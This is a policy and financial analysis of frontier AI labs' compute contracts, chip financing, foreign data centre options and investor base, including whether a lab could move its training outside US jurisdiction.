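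Oracle's contract with OpenAI is larger still. It makes up about 41 percent of the OpenAI contracts that AIStockWire lists, and all of the AI compute contracts the newsletter lists for Oracle. OpenAI would therefore struggle to replace Oracle, as would Oracle to find another customer of that size. The capacity belongs to the Stargate project, whose first campus is in Abilene, Texas. OpenAI has not published the cancellation terms, so outsiders cannot tell how much it would owe if it canceled.

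### CoreWeave and Lambda

CoreWeave, one of the best-known neoclouds, announced a multi-year agreement with Anthropic in April 2026. Press reports valued it at about $6.8 billion, roughly a sixth of the value of the Nscale deal. Cape Fear Advisors found no mention of the agreement in either company's 2026 SEC filings, so its terms are much less clear than those of Anthropic's cloud contracts.

Lambda's contract is about five times as large as CoreWeave's but less certain. About $34.9 billion of Anthropic's commitment ends if Lambda fails to lease the data centre it plans to use. Anthropic counts the contract among its obligations despite this condition.

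Neoclouds often face this problem because they have little money of their own compared with the cost of what they promise to build. A neocloud typically signs a customer first, then uses the contract to borrow money for the chips and the building, whereas Amazon or Google can start building with cash from their other businesses. In October 2026 Musk wrote that debt markets had "almost entirely shut off access to money" for companies without substantial revenue from outside AI data centres, and predicted that many neoclouds would fail or merge. Musk has an interest in saying this because he competes with them to sell compute. But a week later Anthropic added a similar warning to its S-1, telling investors that suppliers who depended on outside financing might deliver late, raise their prices or fail to deliver.

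Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the research firm PitchBook, told Lauricella in *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* that capacity a lab has under contract differs from capacity that has power, permits and a working connection. When a project runs late, the lab must limit its customers' usage, turn new customers away or buy scarcer compute elsewhere. A count of suppliers therefore overstates how many alternatives a lab has at any moment.

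Some outside suppliers are older and steadier companies. Akamai, an American firm best known for delivering web content, agreed to supply Anthropic with about $11.6 billion of services over seven years. The contract is worth about 39 percent of Akamai's revenue each year, which makes Anthropic a far more important customer to Akamai than to Google or Microsoft.

### Anthropic Direct

Anthropic is also trying to rely less on cloud companies of any kind. Under its Anthropic Direct programme, it leases data centres and chips through partners instead of buying a finished cloud service. Forlini describes this as Anthropic setting up its own data centres, which is true in that Anthropic will be their only user, though it will not own most of what is in them.

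Anthropic's partners find the land, secure the electricity, provide the building and run it. Other companies own the chips and lease them to Anthropic. Anthropic commits to the building early and to the chips later, when it has a better idea of what it needs. This makes sense because a site with enough power takes years to prepare, while a new generation of chips can make the previous one poor value. Anthropic also expects the programme to cost less over time, and plans to use it to replace the short-term compute that hurt its profits in the third quarter.

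One partnership involves foreign owners. In August 2026, the Australian financial group Macquarie (2026) announced Theseus Infrastructure, a new company that will build data centres and lease them to Anthropic. Funds that Macquarie manages will own it jointly with GIC, an investment fund owned by the Singaporean state. The partners will look for sites in the United States first, so Anthropic could lease data centres from foreign owners without moving any chips out of the country.

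Anthropic has signed other long leases with American companies. Under a 20-year lease, TeraWulf, which began as a bitcoin miner, will deliver about 401 megawatts at a campus in Hawesville, Kentucky, between late 2027 and early 2028. Anthropic also has a 20-year, $9.1 billion deal with another bitcoin miner, Riot Platforms, according to Channel Insider's *Anthropic Inks $45B Cloud Computing Deal With Nscale Ahead of IPO*. Bitcoin miners are useful partners because they already control sites with large power connections.

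Forlini puts Anthropic's rent under the programme at $125.2 billion over five years, before interest. This probably partly overlaps with the $161.2 billion of Broadcom leases, so adding the two figures would count some chips twice. Anthropic bought only $482 million of property and equipment in the first half of 2026, while its leases that had not yet begun came to about $321.4 billion by the end of June, as Global Data Center Hub notes. Other companies carry the buildings and machines on their books, and they can borrow to build them because Anthropic has promised to pay.

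Some of Anthropic's power agreements run for 20 years, while its chip leases run for five. After it returns the first chips, Anthropic will still be paying for power at an American site unless it can transfer the agreement to someone else. Its minimum commitments to the three hyperscalers all end by 2036, so the power agreements may tie it to particular places in the United States for longer than the clouds do, even though the programme was meant to free it from the large clouds.

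Broadcom, Google and Amazon help Anthropic pay for this with up to $77 billion in combined financing. Broadcom provides the largest share by accepting notes worth up to $42 billion in place of chip rent. Rijo found that the interest rises from 9 to 13 percent for notes issued during what the contract calls a "Breach Period". If Anthropic issued the full $42 billion in notes, it would defer rent equal to about a third of the $125.2 billion.

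The rest is the conditional financing of up to $20 billion from Google and up to $15 billion from Amazon. Amazon's offer expires in spring 2029, 30 months after Anthropic's listing. Anthropic says it wants to depend less on companies that compete with it, but Google and Amazon are two of the three companies financing its infrastructure.

### One set of chips, from lender to lab

Broadcom's notes cover only part of the money behind Anthropic's chips. Outside lenders provide another part through a company that exists only to buy chips and lease them out, and that has about $35 billion of debt. Cape Fear Advisors traced this financing through the filings of four other companies, because Anthropic had published no accounts at the time.

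The money originally comes from investors who buy the leasing company's debt. Apollo and Blackstone, two American investment firms, arranged the sale. In June 2026, Augment described the plan as three classes of notes, worth about $6 billion, $25 billion and $4.5 billion. The two larger classes were senior, so their holders get paid first.

The leasing company uses this money to buy Google's TPUs and leases them to Anthropic, which uses them in data centres that other companies provide. The leasing company repays its lenders with Anthropic's rent. Anthropic gets the use of some $35 billion of chips without having to raise the money to buy them, and according to reports in June, the parties hoped to keep the debt off Anthropic's balance sheet.

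Lenders would normally hesitate over such a deal because AI chips lose value quickly, and if Anthropic stopped paying, the lenders would be left with used machines that suit only some customers. Broadcom therefore guarantees $29 billion of the debt, or about 83 percent. If Anthropic's rent falls short, the lenders can turn to Broadcom, a large and profitable company with its own reasons to want the chips sold.

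When Broadcom reported the guarantee to the SEC, it referred to Anthropic only as "a customer". But it had named Anthropic in a press release with Apollo and Blackstone, so outsiders could infer who the customer was. Filings by Google, Apollo and Athene, Apollo's insurance company, also gave details of the same financing, but none of these documents described the whole arrangement.

If Anthropic left the United States, it could take these chips only with the consent of the leasing company that owns them and any US export licence that applied. The lenders would presumably object, because the chips are their collateral and would be harder to recover abroad. The arrangers, guarantor and chip designers are all American companies, although the investors who bought the notes may come from anywhere.

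### Changing suppliers and changing countries

These contracts reduce Anthropic's dependence on Microsoft, Amazon and Google, the kind of dependence that worried the FTC in 2025. If one of the three raised its prices or held back chips, Anthropic could turn to other suppliers, at least once the new data centres open.

These suppliers do little to help a lab leave the United States. A lab that replaces Amazon with SpaceX changes who owns its machines, but the machines are still in the United States and an American company still designed the chips. With Theseus, the building's owners are foreign, but US officials can inspect a building in Texas or Kentucky, or order its power cut, whoever owns it. To get out of their direct reach, a lab has to move its machines abroad. To escape the pressure they can apply through suppliers, it also has to find chips that do not depend on American companies.

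SpaceX and the neoclouds run mostly on Nvidia GPUs, so the more work Anthropic shifts from the hyperscalers to those chips, the less engineering time a move abroad would take. Anthropic would still need a location with enough chips.

Having many suppliers may also change how the government could pressure a lab. If a lab has only one compute supplier, a quiet request to that supplier might be enough. A lab with ten American suppliers could survive the loss of one, so officials would probably need a formal order covering them all. They could issue such an order, but it would be public and open to challenge in court.

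### Nscale, a British supplier in West Virginia

Nscale is the best test of whether a foreign supplier can loosen these ties, because it should be the most able of Anthropic's large suppliers to take the lab beyond the US government's reach. It is based in London, has an English parent company, and grew out of an Australian company, Arkon Energy (Rijo 2026, *Nscale loses $1.02bn in six months*). Aker, a Norwegian investment company, owns more than 5 percent of Nscale and calls it its second-largest holding, according to Data Centre Review's *Anthropic reportedly behind Nscale’s $45bn AI compute contract*.

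Under a six-year contract signed in August 2026, Anthropic will pay Nscale, a British company, up to $44.6 billion for 460 megawatts of capacity. Nscale will provide it using Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips in the first of three buildings at its Monarch campus in Mason County, West Virginia. It expects to open the building by late 2027. Nscale got the site by agreeing in March 2026 to buy an American company, American Intelligence & Power Corporation. According to Latham & Watkins' *Latham Advises Nscale on Acquisition of American Intelligence & Power Corporation* (2026), the campus could eventually generate more than 8 gigawatts of its own power.

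Google and Microsoft were also in talks to rent the capacity (Capelouto, 2026, *Google and Microsoft were in talks for Nscale compute deal*). Microsoft had signed a letter of intent for the site in March and then dropped out. Anthropic was therefore competing with two of its cloud suppliers for space in an unbuilt data center.

Most of the money will go to American chips. The Next Web's *Anthropic signs $45B compute deal with Britain’s Nscale* cites planning documents that put the cost of the campus and its power plant at about $71 billion, including $47 billion for chips. Nvidia also owns more than 5 percent of Nscale in non-voting shares (杨, 2026, *AI数据中心公司Nscale公开递交美股IPO申请，英伟达持股超5%*), and it committed $2 billion of the more than $3 billion in convertible debt that Nscale raised in September. Even so, Nscale told investors that Nvidia is not obliged to prioritize it when chips are scarce.

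Nscale also may not be able to deliver. It lost $1.69 billion in the first nine months of 2026 on revenue of $307.5 million, and its debt grew from $137.4 million to $5.5 billion between June and September. *Nscale's IPO filing shows $5.5bn of debt* (Dina, 2026) reports that the Anthropic campus alone needs at least $30 billion more. Nscale has promised only its "best efforts" to find the money. It hopes to raise some of it by listing in New York, which would also bring it under the SEC's disclosure rules. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned on the day Nscale filed its latest figures, and investors expected Nvidia to slow its dealmaking.

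Nscale's nationality makes little difference to what the US government can do at the Monarch campus in West Virginia. English law governs the parent company's directors and shareholders, but federal and state officials have the same powers over Monarch as over any other campus in the state. US export rules would also cover any controlled chips Nscale shipped from there to Britain, whether or not the shipment needed a licence.

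Nscale's European sites would be harder for the US government to control. The company has large projects in Norway and Portugal, and in April 2026 it agreed to add more than 30,000 Nvidia chips to Microsoft's existing lease at Narvik, in northern Norway. If Anthropic rented capacity there, US officials could not enter the building or cut its power. But US export rules can still apply to a controlled chip after its sale to a foreign company, including when the owner wants to send it to another country. The US government could also require a licence for new shipments and refuse to grant one. Nscale could keep running the chips it already had, but it would have trouble replacing them or adding more, and a frontier lab needs a supplier that can do both.

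## Data centres outside the United States

Most of the world's AI compute is in the United States, and American companies run a large part of the rest. A lab that wanted machines beyond the direct reach of US officials would therefore have a small market to choose from.

### How much AI compute is abroad

Many estimates of the American share of AI computing come from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware, but they don't all measure the same thing. According to *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, the United States had almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters in May 2025, and the European Union had less than 5 percent. That estimate uses the dataset behind *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which covered only 10 to 20 percent of the world's total because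 companies disclose their machines unevenly. The researchers still thought the national shares were broadly right. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026), who also used Epoch's data, treated the Chinese numbers as a minimum, so the American share may be somewhat overstated.

In October 2026 Epoch AI published a count of AI compute based on chip shipments rather than known data centre sites. Nearly all advanced AI chips go through Taiwan for packaging, a late step in manufacturing, so customs records show where they went next. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts 72 percent of the AI compute added since 2022 in the United States and about 10 percent in China. The American share was 78 percent for the first half of 2026 alone, according to *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), which suggests that it is growing. Customs records don't prove that chips stayed where they landed, but they cover much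 more of the market than a list of known sites.

Measuring by ownership gives a similar figure. Another Epoch AI estimate found that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. The estimate includes chips they keep abroad but leaves out other American owners, such as SpaceX. Stanford University's AI institute, Stanford HAI (2026), counts buildings, so a small server hall has the same weight as Colossus II.

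| Estimate | American figure | What it counts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Phillips-Robins and colleagues, May 2025 | Almost 75 percent | Computing power of known large clusters, by location |
| Epoch AI, 2022 to 2026 | 72 percent | AI compute added since 2022, by destination |
| Epoch AI, first half of 2026 | 78 percent | New AI compute only, by destination |
| Epoch AI, end of 2025 | 71 percent | AI compute that five American companies own, in any country |
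| Stanford HAI, 2026 | 5,427 data centres, over ten times any other country | Data centres of every size |

To move abroad, a lab of OpenAI's size would need more than a third of all the AI compute outside the United States, or more than half if it could not use what is in China. Those chips already have owners and users. Stanford HAI puts the world's AI compute at 17.1 million H100-equivalents, a unit that compares every chip with Nvidia's H100, a GPU from 2022. If 28 percent of that is outside the United States, the rest of the world has about 4.8 million. Epoch AI estimates from OpenAI's disclosed power capacity that the company has about 1.7 million. The fractions are approximate because these estimates may not refer to the same date.

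### Territory, company and chips

Governments that worry about depending on foreign computing often talk of "compute sovereignty". In *人工智能计算主权* (AI compute sovereignty), Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu break this vague term into three parts: the amount of AI compute on a country's territory, the nationality of the companies that own the data centres, and the nationality of the companies whose chips are inside them.

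A study covered nine large public cloud companies with about 70 percent of the world market and 225 cloud regions, which are groups of large connected data centres. AI chips were available in 132 of the regions, spread over 33 countries, and 24 of those countries had chips suitable for training, according to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*. American companies ran 87 of the 132 regions, Chinese companies 39 and European companies six, The Decoder reports. Only 26 of the 132 were in the United States, so at least 61 of the American-run regions must be abroad.

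The number of cloud regions is a poor measure of computing capacity. Prabhakar, R S and colleagues (2026), in *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation*, warn against treating a general cloud region as a large cluster of AI chips. The United States has about a fifth of the regions in this count and nearly three-quarters of the world's AI compute, so a typical region abroad must have far less AI compute than an American one. A country can have several cloud regions but no data centre capable of training a frontier model.

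*How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) catalogued 775 existing and planned data centre projects outside the United States, from public information up to the third quarter of 2024. American companies operated 18 percent of the projects but 48 percent of their total value, and 56 percent of the value of projects that reportedly involved AI. The paper could not identify an operator for a quarter of the AI projects' value, so the American share of that value could be higher.

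In international law, a state can claim jurisdiction over a data centre outside the United States on the territorial principle if the site is within its borders, and on the nationality principle if one of its own companies operates it.

If Anthropic moved its training to Amazon's data centres in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), it would come under Emirati authority and remain subject to much of the American authority it is under now. Emirati officials can inspect the buildings, tax them and influence how much electricity the state-owned utilities send. US officials cannot enter the buildings, but they can give orders to Amazon, and American law already lets them demand data that American companies store abroad. An American company, either Nvidia or Amazon itself, also designs the chips. The training would be within range of Iran, which struck two of Amazon's data centres in the UAE in March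 2026 and damaged another in Bahrain.

*AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) concludes that neither a headquarters nor a site is enough by itself to give a government control. It finds that Swiss-based companies hold nine positions in the AI supply chain, but only one of the positions has activity on Swiss soil, while Vietnam hosts activity in four positions and has companies in one. Richardson and colleagues add that when several governments have legal claims over the same data centre, the outcome depends on their power to enforce those claims, the company's cooperation and any agreements between the countries.

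Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Amazon and OpenAI have responded to demand for independence from American companies by offering "sovereign" AI products, which give a country more say over where its data is kept and how models run there. The Stanford HAI study of these products found that they increase local control, but it concludes, in a passage quoted by CIO Dive, that buyers will "remain structurally dependent" on the sellers.

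In the Oxford count, only the United States, China and a handful of European countries have data centres on their own soil run by a home-owned cloud company. Most of the chips in that count are Nvidia's, so the European sites probably depend on an American chip designer. The main alternative is the Chinese company Huawei. Its data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, uses Huawei's own chips and has about 7 percent of the computing capacity of the world's largest site, Colossus II, by Epoch AI's November 2026 estimate.

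### The Gulf

The UAE is probably the best foreign location for building quickly. Phillips-Robins and colleagues modelled the lifetime financial value of a 100-megawatt AI data centre in ten countries, and the UAE ranked first and the United States second. The model relies on public data and many debatable assumptions, and the researchers trust the patterns more than any single figure. The clearest pattern is that delay costs more than expensive power or the loss of tax breaks. A typical Emirati project takes about 22 months from approval to running its first chips, compared with 24 months in the United States. Emirati officials can tell state-owned utilities to serve AI projects first, whereas an American developer may have to deal with several utilities, regulators and landowners.

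OpenAI's best-known foreign project is Stargate UAE, a planned one-gigawatt cluster in Abu Dhabi that it announced in May 2025. The Emirati company G42 would build the cluster, and OpenAI and Oracle would operate it. The first 200 megawatts were due in 2026.

During the war between the United States and Iran, Iran's military publicly threatened Stargate UAE, and fighting disrupted the ports of Jebel Ali and Fujairah, which bring in construction materials. By one estimate, the price of war insurance in the Gulf rose nineteen-fold, to $5 million for $100 million of cover. The Carnegie study estimated that in a short war, with a six-month delay and somewhat higher costs, an Emirati data centre would be worth about 1.7 percent less than an American one. In a long war, with a delay of a year, it would be worth 7.8 percent less, and the UAE would fall to sixth place.

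The long-war scenario may be too mild. It assumes that insurance costs 1 percent of capital spending each year, while the quoted price works out at 5 percent of the amount insured. The gap could be smaller if owners insure only part of a site or if prices have fallen since the quote. But insurance would not restore compute that a lab lost in the middle of a training run. Epoch AI was less pessimistic about the industry as a whole. In April 2026 it judged that a long crisis in the Strait of Hormuz probably wouldn't derail the expansion of compute, but could slow data centre construction and disrupt Gulf investment in AI.

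The Gulf may also lack the electricity to replace the United States. A one-gigawatt site running all year uses about 8.8 terawatt-hours, roughly 1 percent of the electricity the Gulf countries together generated in 2023. The five gigawatts that Amazon has agreed to provide to Anthropic would use more than 5 percent of that total. The region could probably power one large site, but supplying a whole lab would add far more demand to grids that some analysts already consider too unreliable for data centres.

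### Britain and Norway

Britain has DeepMind's headquarters and a large pool of AI researchers, but getting electricity there is slow. The Carnegie study estimates an average of 34 months from approval to first operation, including projects that generate their own power. A grid connection takes roughly three years in Scotland and can take five or more elsewhere. The government has announced AI Growth Zones, with cheaper electricity and quicker planning decisions, and hopes they will cut up to five years from the wait for a connection.

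OpenAI's British plan was modest from the start. In September 2025, OpenAI announced Stargate UK with Nscale, beginning with up to 8,000 Nvidia chips in early 2026 and a possible expansion to 31,000. Stargate's Abilene campus had about 100,000 chips by December 2025, which accounted for just over 200 megawatts. At that rate, 31,000 chips would need around 60 megawatts.

In July 2025 OpenAI announced a bigger project, Stargate Norway, near Narvik, where Nscale and Aker would build 230 megawatts of capacity and might add another 290. They aimed to install 100,000 Nvidia chips by the end of 2026. Even the full site would have only 520 megawatts, and an announcement is weak evidence of working capacity. Microsoft also rents from Nscale at Narvik, so a lab that wanted more space there would compete with one of the largest cloud companies.

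Norway, Sweden, Denmark and Finland have tried to attract data centres with some mix of low energy taxes, quick permits and spending on the grid. Finland ranks just behind the UAE and the United States in the Carnegie model, which doesn't include Norway. Finnish authorities handle several permits at once, and wind farms have given the country spare power, although its transmission lines have bottlenecks. The cold climate helps less than its reputation suggests, because in the model a hot location adds $60 million in cooling costs over the life of a 100-megawatt site, about a ninth of the cost of a one-year delay.

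### The European Union

The gap between planned and operating computing capacity is especially wide in the European Union. Europe's large publicly reported AI data centres together appear to have less computing power than one campus in New Carlisle, Indiana, where Anthropic uses Amazon's chips.

The European Commission has responded with a programme of "AI gigafactories", large computing centres that would each hold around 100,000 AI chips. The Commission received 76 non-binding expressions of interest in June 2025, the same month that OpenAI's site in Abilene received its first Nvidia chips. By December, when Abilene was running about 100,000 of them, the Commission was still preparing its formal call for proposals, which it later delayed. Nobody had started building a gigafactory by June 2026.

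The Commission first promised up to five sites under the programme. In November 2026 its president, Ursula von der Leyen, told EU leaders in Dublin that Europe planned seven, at a cost of about €30 billion, as the Chinese news agency Xinhua reported in *EU leaders discuss AI competitiveness, agree on Ukraine peace talks team*. If each site still holds 100,000 chips and uses as much power per chip as Abilene, all seven would need about 1.4 gigawatts, less than a third of the new capacity in Anthropic's deal with Amazon.

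Private projects may move sooner, and some member states are much better prepared than others. France has identified twelve sites where it has already settled the land permits, and four more near power stations that could get a grid connection almost immediately. It is also pursuing a joint venture worth more than $30 billion with the UAE's investment fund MGX. In Germany a typical project takes 42 months, the longest in the Carnegie study, and some developers are reportedly going to Belgium instead.

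A lab that moved to the EU but kept American cloud suppliers such as Amazon or Microsoft might still lose customers with sensitive work. The EU's Cloud and AI Development Act sets four levels of sovereignty, with stricter demands for European ownership as the work becomes more sensitive. Tech Policy Press describes the Act's aim as keeping non-European providers from running the infrastructure for sensitive work.

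### The price of one gigawatt

Building its own gigawatt of data centre capacity outside the United States might cost a lab about $51 billion, judging by the closest available comparison, Nscale's Monarch campus. The campus and its power plant are estimated to cost $71 billion, including $47 billion for chips. The per-gigawatt figure assumes that all three buildings will match the first one's 460 megawatts, giving the campus 1.38 gigawatts.

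An American cost estimate works reasonably well for a foreign site because most of the money goes on equipment that costs about the same everywhere. According to Bank of America research cited in the Carnegie study, computing equipment makes up about 80 percent of capital spending on a data centre. At Monarch, chips make up 66 percent, but that figure may leave out some networking and other hardware, and building its own power plant raises Monarch's other costs.

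The study doesn't give a price for power equipment, but its estimates imply a minimum. Doubling the cost of gas turbines would lower the value of a 100-megawatt site by $168 million, so the turbines for a gigawatt must cost at least $1.7 billion. Doubling the price of electricity would lower the site's value by $441 million, which implies about $4.4 billion of electricity for a gigawatt over the life of the site, after tax and in today's money.

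| Part of a one-gigawatt site | Approximate cost | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chips and other computing equipment | $34 billion to $41 billion | Monarch's chip budget, or 80 percent of the total |
| Gas turbines on the site | At least $1.7 billion | Effect of doubled turbine costs in the Carnegie model |
| Buildings, cooling, electrical systems and the rest | $9 billion to $16 billion | What remains of $51 billion |
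| Electricity over the life of the site | $4.4 billion, on top of the $51 billion | Effect of doubled electricity prices in the Carnegie model |

These rough figures assume that costs rise in line with size, and they use American electricity prices. But chips are such a large part of the total that big errors elsewhere would not change it much. In a country where power cost twice as much, the total would rise by about $4.4 billion. If the United States put a 20 percent tariff on Taiwanese servers, a foreign site would avoid about $1.7 billion in costs.

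Time is the harder problem. If a government approved the project in December 2026, a typical schedule would bring the first chips online in October 2028 in the UAE, October 2029 in Britain and June 2030 in Germany. In the Carnegie model, filling the site then takes another twelve months. These schedules are for a 100-megawatt site and exclude the time to find land and get planning permission. A gigawatt site would probably take longer, because on-site gas works well for hundreds of megawatts but becomes difficult at larger sizes.

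In the model, each year of delay reduces the value of a 100-megawatt site by about $550 million, or $5.5 billion for a gigawatt site. At the gigawatt scale, Britain's extra ten months compared with the United States would therefore cost about $4.6 billion. A determined company or a generous government could cover that loss, but a lab could not easily buy compute to use in the meantime.

A frontier lab also needs more than one gigawatt. Anthropic's April 2026 deals with Amazon and with Google and Broadcom cover up to about ten gigawatts. Building that much abroad would cost more than $500 billion at Monarch's prices. The $131.9 billion that Anthropic held in September would pay for about two and a half gigawatts, with nothing left for salaries or other expenses. Borrowing and leasing could fund more capacity, as they do in the United States, if lenders would accept collateral in a new country.

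At Monarch's price per gigawatt, seven EU gigafactories with a combined 1.4 gigawatts would cost about $72 billion. That is more than twice the EU's budget of €30 billion (roughly $34 billion). The gap might be because the sites would use cheaper chips or open with fewer of them, or because the €30 billion covers only the first stage.

A site that looks large at approval may also look small by the time it opens. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for power capacity at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. If that trend lasted until a British site opened in October 2029, the record would be about ten times what it was when the site was approved, though Epoch's analysis runs only to 2028.

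### American limits that push building abroad

The American lead depends on building quickly, and that is getting harder. Connecting a new source of power to the US grid took an average of five years in 2023, up from less than two in the early 2000s. Large transformers take more than two years to arrive, and sometimes five. Many developers avoid the wait for a grid connection by burning gas on site, but GE Vernova, one of the largest makers of gas turbines, is sold out through 2028. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, has said power is the company's biggest constraint.

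Data centres are also losing local support in the United States. Polls show that they are unpopular, and legislators in Virginia, Georgia and Oklahoma, which had welcomed them, have proposed bills to block new ones. Some members of Congress want a national moratorium. Phillips-Robins and colleagues expect the broadest of these efforts to fail. But in their model, even a one-year delay to American projects would drop the United States from second place to fifth, behind the UAE, Finland, Canada and India.

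So far, developers have mostly responded by moving to another state, which Phillips-Robins and colleagues call "jurisdictional arbitrage". Opponents of safety rules predict a similar response, but with companies leaving the country. In Texas, Stargate got its first permit for gas turbines within two weeks of applying. The Texas grid operator connects new power plants in two to three years, compared with five to seven elsewhere, because it lets them start before it has finished upgrading the lines and cuts their output when the lines are full. The grid may also have more room than the queues suggest, since developers drop about two-thirds of data centre requests when utilities ask them to pay for their place.

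Building data centres abroad would give companies access to other countries' grids, but it wouldn't solve every American shortage, since foreign projects need transformers and turbines from many of the same manufacturers. Phillips-Robins and colleagues argue that the United States cannot build enough by itself. They would like more of the expansion to take place in allied democracies, partly so that less of it goes to the Gulf.

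Customers are another reason to build abroad. Many countries' privacy and data laws require companies to process some information locally, and services such as live translation work badly when the data centre is too far away. But this demand is for running models rather than training them, and a company can spread that work over many medium-sized sites. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) make the same distinction for governments in *Sovereign by necessity?*. They think that most countries could control the machines that run AI models on their soil, but that almost none could train frontier models at the leaders' pace.

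An American lab may therefore have considerable foreign capacity while still training its models at home. That capacity would make a later move abroad somewhat easier, because the lab would already have local staff, power contracts and a relationship with the host government. It would also give that government leverage over the lab. Phillips-Robins and colleagues observe that officials can regulate and inspect a company more easily once it has invested in buildings on their territory, and a lab that went abroad to avoid American rules would have to invest tens of billions of dollars before it trained anything.

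## Private funding rounds and who could replace US investors

Frontier labs pay for compute before they know how much revenue it will bring in, and investors cover the shortfall. In the third quarter of 2026, OpenAI had revenue of $10 billion, almost three times as much as a year earlier, and an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, according to *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026). The loss fell from $1.50 per dollar of revenue in the second quarter to about $1.09 in the third, but the total loss grew by $800 million.

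金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026) points out that the adjusted figure excludes $2.6 billion that OpenAI paid its staff in shares. The figure also differs from the cash OpenAI spent, because a company may pay suppliers before or after it records the cost. With those caveats, a year of losses at the third-quarter rate would total about $44 billion.

OpenAI's plans require more than that. *OpenAI funding round valuation cut to $1.25tn as UAE and Coatue lead* (Dina, 2026) reports that in February 2026 OpenAI told investors it aimed to spend about $600 billion on compute by 2030. Over five years, that averages $120 billion a year, more than twice OpenAI's annualised revenue of about $50 billion in September. Future customers may pay for much of this spending, but OpenAI has to sign the compute contracts before it has those customers.

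Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculates that Anthropic, by contrast, still had about $131 billion of the roughly $141 billion it had raised, and that its cash flow in the first half of 2026 was positive. In June, before Anthropic's accounts were public, the PitchBook analyst Rolfes (2026), in *Anthropic*, had described $126.8 billion of investors' money as "deployed", but most of it was still in the bank. Anthropic has raised so much mainly to cover what it has agreed to buy and to reassure suppliers, who are more willing to build for a customer that can clearly pay.

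Investors cannot take back money they have already paid for shares, so past funding does little to keep a lab in the United States. The need for more money does much more to keep it there, and OpenAI currently needs new money more than Anthropic does.

### Anthropic's $65 billion round

The largest labs have raised most of their money in *mega-rounds*, private sales of shares that each raise billions of dollars. On 28 May 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that it had raised $65 billion in its Series H funding round. The round valued the company at $965 billion *post-money*, meaning the valuation includes the new cash. In February, investors had valued it at $380 billion.

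Four American investment firms led the round: Altimeter Capital, Dragoneer, Greenoaks and Sequoia Capital. Five other American firms and Singapore's GIC co-led it. The significant investors included Temasek, another Singaporean state investment company, and MGX, an Abu Dhabi fund that specialises in AI.

Cloud companies provided $15 billion of the $65 billion, all of which they had promised before the round. Amazon provided $5 billion. Anthropic did not say who provided the other $10 billion, but Google had agreed in the spring to buy about that amount of shares. The round therefore raised at most $50 billion that investors had not already promised. The cloud companies' investment came with spending commitments that Anthropic had made to them.

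Three memory chip makers also invested, one American (Micron) and two South Korean (Samsung and SK Hynix). Anthropic did not disclose how much each investor paid, so outsiders cannot calculate the foreign share of the round, but the list of lead investors suggests that Americans provided most of the money.

New investors put in $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion, which bought them only 6.7 percent of Anthropic. Dozens of firms shared that stake, and none was in a strong position to tell Anthropic where to operate.

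### OpenAI's $122 billion round

OpenAI's round in early 2026 was almost twice as large and depended on far fewer investors. In February, OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) announced $110 billion from three companies: $50 billion from Amazon, $30 billion from Nvidia and $30 billion from SoftBank, a Japanese technology investor. By the end of March, other investors had brought the total to $122 billion, at a post-money valuation of $852 billion.

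Amazon and Nvidia, two of OpenAI's American suppliers, provided about two-thirds of the money, and SoftBank provided another quarter. Without the two suppliers, OpenAI would have raised at most $42 billion. Converge Digest lists MGX and four American firms as leading the round alongside SoftBank. Those five led the sale of the last $10 billion or so, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Set to Raise $10 Billion From MGX, Coatue, Thrive* (2026).

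Banks could not have filled that gap with ordinary credit. At the close of the round, OpenAI had an unused credit line of about $4.7 billion, which would cover less than six weeks of losses at the third-quarter rate.

OpenAI received the $122 billion in installments. Nvidia and SoftBank each paid their last $10 billion around the start of October. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026) reported that $35 billion of Amazon's $50 billion depended on OpenAI either going public or reaching a technological milestone. 凤凰网's *曝OpenAI融资再落袋200亿美元，英伟达、软银和亚马逊已出资约90%* (2026) reports, citing the news site The Information, that Amazon has now paid in full. If that is right, OpenAI either reached the milestone or persuaded Amazon to relax the condition, since it has not gone public.

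Paying in stages gives an investor influence that its shares may not. In 2025, SoftBank agreed to provide OpenAI with up to $40 billion, but could cut that to $20 billion if OpenAI did not restructure as a for-profit company by the end of the year. OpenAI completed the restructuring in October. In principle, an investor with no vote on a lab's location could make its remaining payments depend on where the lab is located.

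### Foreign investors and their rights

Foreign investors already own significant parts of American labs. Some are *sovereign wealth funds*, which are state-owned investment funds. SoftBank, a private-sector company listed in Tokyo, has by far the largest disclosed foreign stake.

| Investor | Home | Known investments in OpenAI and Anthropic | Board or voting rights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SoftBank | Japan | About $64.6 billion for roughly 13 percent of OpenAI | No known right to appoint a director |
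| MGX | Abu Dhabi | OpenAI and Anthropic, amounts undisclosed | None disclosed |
| GIC | Singapore | Led Anthropic's Series G and co-led its Series H, amounts undisclosed | None disclosed |
| Temasek | Singapore | Anthropic's Series H, amount undisclosed | None disclosed |
| Qatar Investment Authority | Qatar | Anthropic, amount undisclosed | None disclosed |

The lead investor in a funding round usually negotiates the price and puts in one of the larger amounts, but does not necessarily get a board seat. GIC led Anthropic's Series G in February 2026, and there is no public sign that it gained a say in running the company (GIC, 2026).

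Both labs also have governance structures that limit investors' power. A non-profit, the OpenAI Foundation, appoints OpenAI's directors and can remove them. SoftBank could therefore own 13 percent of the company without having a representative on the board.

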